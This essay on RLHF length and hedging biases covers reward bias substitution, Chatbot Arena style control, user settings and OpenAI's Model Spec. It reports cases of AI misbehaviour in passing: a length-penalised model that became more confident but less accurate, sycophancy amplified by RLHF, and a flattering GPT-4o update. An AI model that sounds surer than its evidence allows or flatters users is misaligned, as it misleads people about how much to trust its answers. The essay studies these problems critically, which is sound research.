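A correction can also shorten answers as intended but make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model while subtracting up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens it wrote. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170.

But the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that it was more confident about a right answer than about a wrong one also fell, from 72% to 65%. Models that went through the same training without the penalty showed no such change, so the penalty caused it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

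Length, hedging and other features tend to occur together, and reward models respond to all of them. If training can no longer raise the reward by making answers longer, it does so in some other way, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty also discourages them, and reward models already favour answers without them.

In this case, a developer who shortened answers for users' own good would have taken away something many of them liked and given them worse information. That is a poor result even for someone who thinks paternalism is often justified. But the evidence comes from one small language model and a crude penalty that favours brevity however short an answer already is. Dropping a length term from the reward may do less harm.

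Developers of corrections rarely look for this problem, so it is hard to know how common it is. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias instead of moving it. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these outcomes, because the effect of a corrected reward depends on the language model that training starts from. They recommend examining the answers a model gives after training with the corrected reward, or the answers that the reward scores highest among many candidates. They recommend doing this with at least two starting models and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

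### Arena's rankings without style

Chatbot Arena's operators, by contrast, fit their style control formula directly to the votes, so there is no reward model's exaggeration to remove. If controlling for length changes the ranking, it removes something that influenced voters.

Some of the changes were large. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original posting of the analysis by Li and colleagues, gives each model's rank before and after the correction for length and formatting:

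| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Length had a weight of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, which had the next largest effect. Two small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones fell sharply after the correction, which fits the suspicion that their style had raised their rankings.

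The votes don't prove it, however, because longer answers may also tend to be better, as Li and colleagues warn. Grok-2 mini might have fallen twelve places because it padded its answers, or partly because voters valued explanations that needed the extra length.

Arena later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of controls. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped on its leaderboard, while Claude 3.7 rose. Voters preferred very positive answers to neutral ones 64% of the time. They also preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some had asked the model to make fun of them. Those voters had asked for the tone, so treating it as decoration would misdescribe their choice.

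Correcting a ranking overrides voters less than correcting a reward does, because anyone who likes long answers can still consult the uncorrected ranking, while users of a model trained on the corrected reward get only that model's answers.

### An experiment to separate the three

An experiment could measure how much exaggeration, mistaken belief and lasting taste each contribute. It would begin by pairing short answers with two kinds of longer answer, one that repeats the same facts in more words and one that adds true and relevant detail. Without both kinds, raters' dislike of padding could hide their taste for detail. For a similar purpose, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to separate content quality from wordiness in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*.

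Isolating one feature is hard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* acknowledges that what it measured as a reward for agreement may partly reflect a liking for an encouraging style. People would therefore have to check that the two versions in each pair match in other respects.

The reward model would score every pair of answers, and two randomly chosen groups of raters would judge the same pairs. Only one group would know that both answers were correct and have enough time to read them. The difference between the weight that the reward model and the uninformed group give to length would measure how much the model exaggerates those raters' preference. The difference between the two groups would measure how much of the preference comes from mistaken belief. The informed group's remaining preference for length would be lasting taste.

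This would take far more judgments than the 100 or so pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each feature. Suppose one answer is always three times as long as the other. Raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time if length has a weight of 0.8, and 56% of the time if the weight is 0.5. The developer would need about 2,900 independent choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A company that already collects hundreds of thousands of ratings could afford this.

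For confidence, the pairs would differ in tone instead, and the informed group would need to know how often answers in each tone are right.

The last step would be to train language models with length weighted at each of the measured levels and at zero, then compare the length, accuracy and confidence of their answers. This would show whether a correction that seems right in theory has moved the problem from length to accuracy or confidence. In 2024, Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials on the effects of length and formatting. Such trials could separate the effect of length from that of quality, but they would separate voters' beliefs from their tastes only if some voters also learned which answers were right.

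Comparing the reward model with ordinary raters on the same pairs takes the fewest resources of any part of the experiment. A developer who made only this comparison, and corrected the reward model only until it matched the raters, would remove its exaggeration of their preference for long answers without having to decide whether that preference is right.

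## Whether settings, better-informed raters and published rules meet the objection

Even after removing a reward model's exaggeration, a developer must decide how the finished model should answer people who give no instructions about style. A middle position between deferring to raters and overruling them is that developers may correct the default, as long as users can easily choose something else.

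### Why some default is unavoidable

The middle position draws on Thaler and Sunstein's idea of a nudge. By their definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nudge leaves every option open and doesn't significantly change people's economic incentives. For example, when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan automatically but lets them leave whenever they like, more people save. Like the cafeteria director, the employer can't avoid having some influence.

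Answer length works similarly. If someone asks what inflation is without saying how much they want to read, the model still has to decide whether to write one paragraph or ten. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives a similar reason for having defaults. When a user asks for code without further instructions, the model could supply only the code or add a detailed explanation. A developer who leaves the ratings uncorrected has therefore still chosen a default, which is whatever behavior training on raters' tastes produces.

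Critics can still ask developers to choose the default closest to what users request. A developer could also ask new users whether they prefer short or detailed answers, so she wouldn't have to guess for those who reply. But the same person may want one line about a train time and two pages about a mortgage, so a single question can't cover every case.

A correction is a nudge only if it keeps the other options open. Training a model to write briefly could make it worse at writing in detail, even when users ask for it. A developer could test this by requesting long explanations from the model before and after the correction and having people compare them. If the later explanations are worse, the correction has taken an option away, and being able to ask for detail doesn't answer the objection.

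A model also needs some default level of confidence, but the developer can set it by how often the model's answers are right instead of by anyone's taste.

### What a length setting can do

The main assistants already let users change some of this. Anthropic added concise and explanatory styles to Claude in 2024. In late 2025, OpenAI added preset personalities to ChatGPT, such as Friendly and Efficient, and controls for warmth, emojis, and headings and lists. Users can also write their own standing instructions, such as asking for no more than a paragraph unless they say otherwise.

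A setting is a good remedy for differences in how much detail people want. It doesn't make answers worse for other users, and it records what a person wants in general, which a choice between two answers can't do. It also lets the minority choose something different when developers pool everyone's ratings into one reward model.

However, a setting helps only the people who use it. Suppose 60% of users want long answers and 40% want short ones, and one in ten of those who dislike the default changes it. With a long default, 64% of users get the length they want. With a short default, only 46% do. If nine in ten changed it, the figures would be 96% and 94%, and the default would hardly matter.

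Companies publish little about how many chatbot users change their settings, but defaults have had large effects elsewhere. In a well-known comparison of organ donation, 99.98% of people in Austria counted as consenting, because the law presumed consent unless they refused. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12% consented. Austrians and Germans probably didn't differ that much in what they wanted. Chatbot users may be quicker to change a default, since answers of the wrong length annoy them every day, while most people seldom think about donating their organs. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat an unchanged setting as agreement.

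She could make the choice more visible by putting "shorter" and "more detail" buttons under each answer. If many users pressed the same button on the same kind of question, she would have evidence that the default was wrong for it. This evidence would come from users asking for something they were about to read.

Assistants can also adapt to people who never change a setting, but they may guess wrongly. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and added rules on how its models should use memories and earlier conversations. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. An inferred preference must also never override an explicit instruction from the same person. Under these rules, a model shouldn't keep giving short answers to someone who once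 asked for one while in a hurry.

### Why confidence needs a different kind of setting

A setting that made every answer sound sure would suit some users' taste but give them less information. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. If the wording shows which answers are doubtful, a user who checks only that half will look at 80% of the errors, compared with 50% on average for a user who has to choose half at random because every answer sounds equally firm.

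A user who chose this setting and remembered that firm wording no longer meant anything wouldn't be misled, but he would still have lost the warnings. If he forgot, he would trust some answers too much. If he forwarded an answer to a colleague who didn't know about the setting, it could mislead the colleague, who had never agreed to the setting. Developers therefore have good reason not to offer a setting that makes a model sound surer than the evidence allows, even to users who would like one.

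The October 2025 Model Spec was less strict than this about honesty in general. It ruled out lying by default but let users and developers override the rule with an explicit instruction. In one of its examples, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. That user knows the figures are false, so the model isn't misleading him. Someone who asks for confident answers to factual questions can be misled, because he still wants to know the facts and can't tell which answers are guesses.

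An informed adult can reply that he knows models make mistakes and wants a blunt best guess. This is a reasonable request, and a model can meet it without misstating its certainty. For example, a model that is only 60% sure that Newcomen invented his steam engine in 1712 can answer "Probably 1712", which is one word longer than "1712" and gives the user the information he needs. If he prefers numbers, it can write "1712, about 60% sure".

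Models can drop most of what people dislike about hedging without becoming less honest. The same Model Spec told models to avoid stock phrases such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", needless disclaimers and repeated apologies, because they waste time and users may find them condescending. These phrases could appear in almost any answer, so they don't help a reader tell a guess from a fact, whereas "probably" does if the model uses it only when it is unsure.

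Users can also reasonably differ about when a hedge is worth reading. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, g the benefit of leaving the hedge off a right answer, and c the extra harm of leaving it off a wrong one. Plain wording is better on average when

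p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (g + c)

If c is five times g, the model should speak plainly only when it is more than 83% sure. For a medical question, c might be twenty times g, which raises the threshold to 95%. For a guess in a pub quiz, c and g might be equal, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

A developer could let users set this threshold. Someone who chose 50% would know that an unhedged answer meant only "more likely than not", so the wording wouldn't mislead him. He would be deciding how much risk to accept, which is his business, and the model's estimate of its own accuracy wouldn't change. The developer would have to show users what the setting means and apply the ordinary threshold to text written for other people. The setting would also work only if the model's estimate of p was reasonably accurate.

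Settings for length and confidence can affect each other. A terse personality may leave out hedges. The small Llama model trained with a length penalty, for example, became more confident as its answers got shorter. A developer who offers a concise style should test whether its answers still include important warnings.

### When informing raters becomes steering them

Settings take effect after the model is trained. A developer can also improve the ratings by giving raters facts, tools or training before they choose, which seems more respectful than adjusting their choices afterwards.

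Whether this is true depends on what the developer teaches them. In 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published three experiments on whether they could influence people to choose the way a preference model assumes. A preference model is a formula, like Bradley-Terry, for how someone's values turn into choices. In the experiments, people chose which short clips of a simple driving game they thought were better.

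Two preference models can predict different choices between the same two clips. In one model, people choose the clip that earns more points, while in the other they choose the clip in which the driver comes closer to the best possible play. For example, a driver who starts in a bad position and does everything right may score less than one who starts next to the goal and wastes moves.

The researchers tried showing people the quantities that a model assumes they use, training them to follow one model, and changing the wording of the question. All three made people's choices fit the intended model significantly better. The researchers aimed to change how people expressed their values without changing the values themselves, so that the algorithm would interpret the choices correctly.

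In the game, everyone could know how many points each event was worth. There is no such points table for chatbot answers, so it is harder to tell whether training has clarified a rater's values or replaced them. If a developer taught raters to choose "the answer with the most information per word", their ratings would be very consistent because they were applying her rule. Critics could fairly say that she had made her correction before the ratings instead of after them.

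Showing a rater that an answer contains an error gives her a fact she can use for her own purposes, while telling her that good answers are short decides part of what she is supposed to judge. An instruction such as "Consider how long this would take to read" can fall between the two. It draws attention to a real drawback of long answers, but it pushes raters toward short ones if the developer never mentions what readers gain from detail.

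When two answers differ in length, it would help a rater to know whether both are correct, what the asker was trying to do, and roughly how long each takes to read. She could know all this and still prefer the longer one. When they differ in confidence, it would help her to know the model's record, for instance that its unhedged answers to similar questions were right 70% of the time. Telling her this will probably make her like firm wording less, but that alone doesn't make it steering, because she is relying on a fact about how often the model's firmly worded answers are right.

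A developer can check for steering by testing trained raters on pairs of answers where the training shouldn't affect their choice. Suppose she has taught one group to find factual errors. She then gives that group and an untrained group pairs of answers that both groups know are correct, with one plain answer and one with more background in each pair. If the trained group chooses the plain answer much more often, the training has probably changed their taste as well as their ability to spot errors.

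Better information can't give a paid rater the same taste as a user, because the rater still doesn't need the answer. It therefore works well for mistakes about accuracy, which raters and users both want, but less well for detail, where their preferences may differ.

### Rules that users can read and contest

OpenAI comes close to stating the paternalism objection in its revised Model Spec. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), it warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, "risking paternalism or worse". It also rejects the opposite extreme, in which a model follows instructions only literally or tries to win immediate approval.

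OpenAI's solution, which resembles the mildest form of soft paternalism, is for the model to raise considerations and leave the decision to the user. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will eventually want as a decision he has already made.

The revision organises the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Another value is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The other three are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care.

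These values favour the user's own taste in length. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now intends style to adapt to what people prefer. This partly meets the objection, but it leaves open what counts as evidence of a preference. A model could adapt to what a user asks for, what he clicks on, or what raters liked during training, and these can imply different lengths.

It also gives users less to inspect. The October 2025 version listed reasons for longer answers, such as being informative and supplying a complete email instead of a fragment, and for shorter ones, such as not wasting the user's time on redundant text. A user who disagreed could point to a particular line. A general rule that style follows preference is more deferential but harder to contest, because it is harder to catch a model breaking it.

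Deciding what counts as style is a judgment. Mowshowitz objects that, as part of this change, OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he doesn't think are merely stylistic. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. An example where honesty conflicts with a user's wish for reassurance would be more useful.

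OpenAI kept firmer rules on confidence. According to Newsroom America, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Objectivity also remains a strong default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear. This rule concerns viewpoint, but the same reasoning applies to confidence. A model shouldn't assume that a worried person wants false certainty, even though it may safely guess that someone who writes in short sentences wants a short answer.

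Even good published rules only describe intended behaviour, which models may not follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) makes the same point about earlier versions, citing the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Published rules also reveal little about how a developer produced the behaviour. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the first Model Spec as a way to learn what OpenAI intended, but noted that contracts with data suppliers often restrict what companies can disclose about preference data, and that publishing reward models carries more risk than companies think it is worth. A user can therefore read that answers should suit his preferences without learning that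 the developer halved the weight given to raters' taste for longer answers.

### How much a developer should disclose

Dworkin's discussion of nudges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps identify what is missing. People in a cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level, but they may not know that someone put it there to make them eat more of it. A warning on a cigarette packet is more open, since its purpose is obvious. A pension scheme would be more open still if it told employees that it enrols them by default because people tend to stick with whatever they are given.

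Most length corrections resemble the cafeteria at best. Users can see that an answer is short, but not that the developer shortened it on purpose or why. Corrections for confidence are less visible, because a user who reads "probably" can't tell whether it reflects the model's uncertainty or a general push towards caution. A developer could publish one sentence for each correction, giving its direction, rough size and reason. For example, it could write, "Raters preferred longer answers even when the extra text repeated earlier points, so we reduced the reward for length by about a third."

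Disclosure may do developers little harm. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care by George Loewenstein and colleagues, in which a default worked just as well after people learned that someone had chosen it for its effect. Secrecy can do more harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, most of its safeguards were easy to notice, but it also had an invisible one meant to stop people using it to train other AI models. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model*, describes unusual outrage, after which the company apologised and promised a change. The safeguard wasn't paternalistic, because it wasn't there for users' own good, but the episode suggests that people mind hidden limits more than visible ones.

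Publishing a rule does not by itself let people contest it. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec, but the company decides what to do with the replies. The arrangement would be stronger if OpenAI committed to publishing the main objections to a correction and its answer to each.

### Would people agree in advance?

Some philosophers judge paternalism by a contractualist test. Dworkin explains that, on this view, an interference is justified if we would all agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, we might agree to compulsory seat belts because we know we tend to give too little weight to future harms. The test depends on what people would accept beforehand, when the annoyance of wearing a belt isn't influencing them.

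Corrections for misplaced confidence do well on this test. Before asking a question, hardly anyone would want the model to sound as confident in its unreliable answers as in its reliable ones. People might disagree about how many hedges they will tolerate, but they could agree that a hedge should indicate a less reliable answer.

Length is a harder case, because people who enjoy detail have no reason to agree to shorter answers for everyone. They might accept removing repetition, and also a shorter default if they could restore the detail with one click and the model still wrote long answers well. An easy way to opt out makes agreement more likely and reduces the harm when the developer has guessed wrongly.

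The test is weak because usually nobody asks the users. Instead, a developer imagines what well-informed users would accept and concludes that they would accept what she already planned to do. The words "suitable knowledge and suitable motivation" make this easy, since she can attribute any refusal to ignorance or impatience. Critics of preference purification object when economists reason in the same way.

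She could ask people instead, but their answers would depend on how she asked. Dworkin describes experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which people on the left supported nudges illustrated with a liberal aim and opposed the same kinds when illustrated with a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse. If users judge corrections in this way, someone who likes short answers will approve of a correction that shortens them because he likes the result, not because he thinks developers should have the power to make it. A survey could show half the participants a correction that shortens answers and the other half one that lengthens them. If people approved only of the direction they liked, the developer would learn which length they prefer but not whether they accept the practice of correcting raters' tastes.

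In a related test, OpenAI compared how members of the public ranked answers with how one of its models ranked them when told to apply the Model Spec. It found that the two mostly agreed when the model was GPT-5. This is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from the ratings used in that training rather than from the rules. People may also like the answers a rule favours without agreeing to let a company apply it.

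A developer can often get individual users' actual agreement instead of imagining it. A person who knows that he reads too much when he should be working could switch on a setting that keeps answers short for the rest of the day, even if he asks for more. When the model declines to expand an answer, it is enforcing his earlier decision. Because he consented, this isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition.
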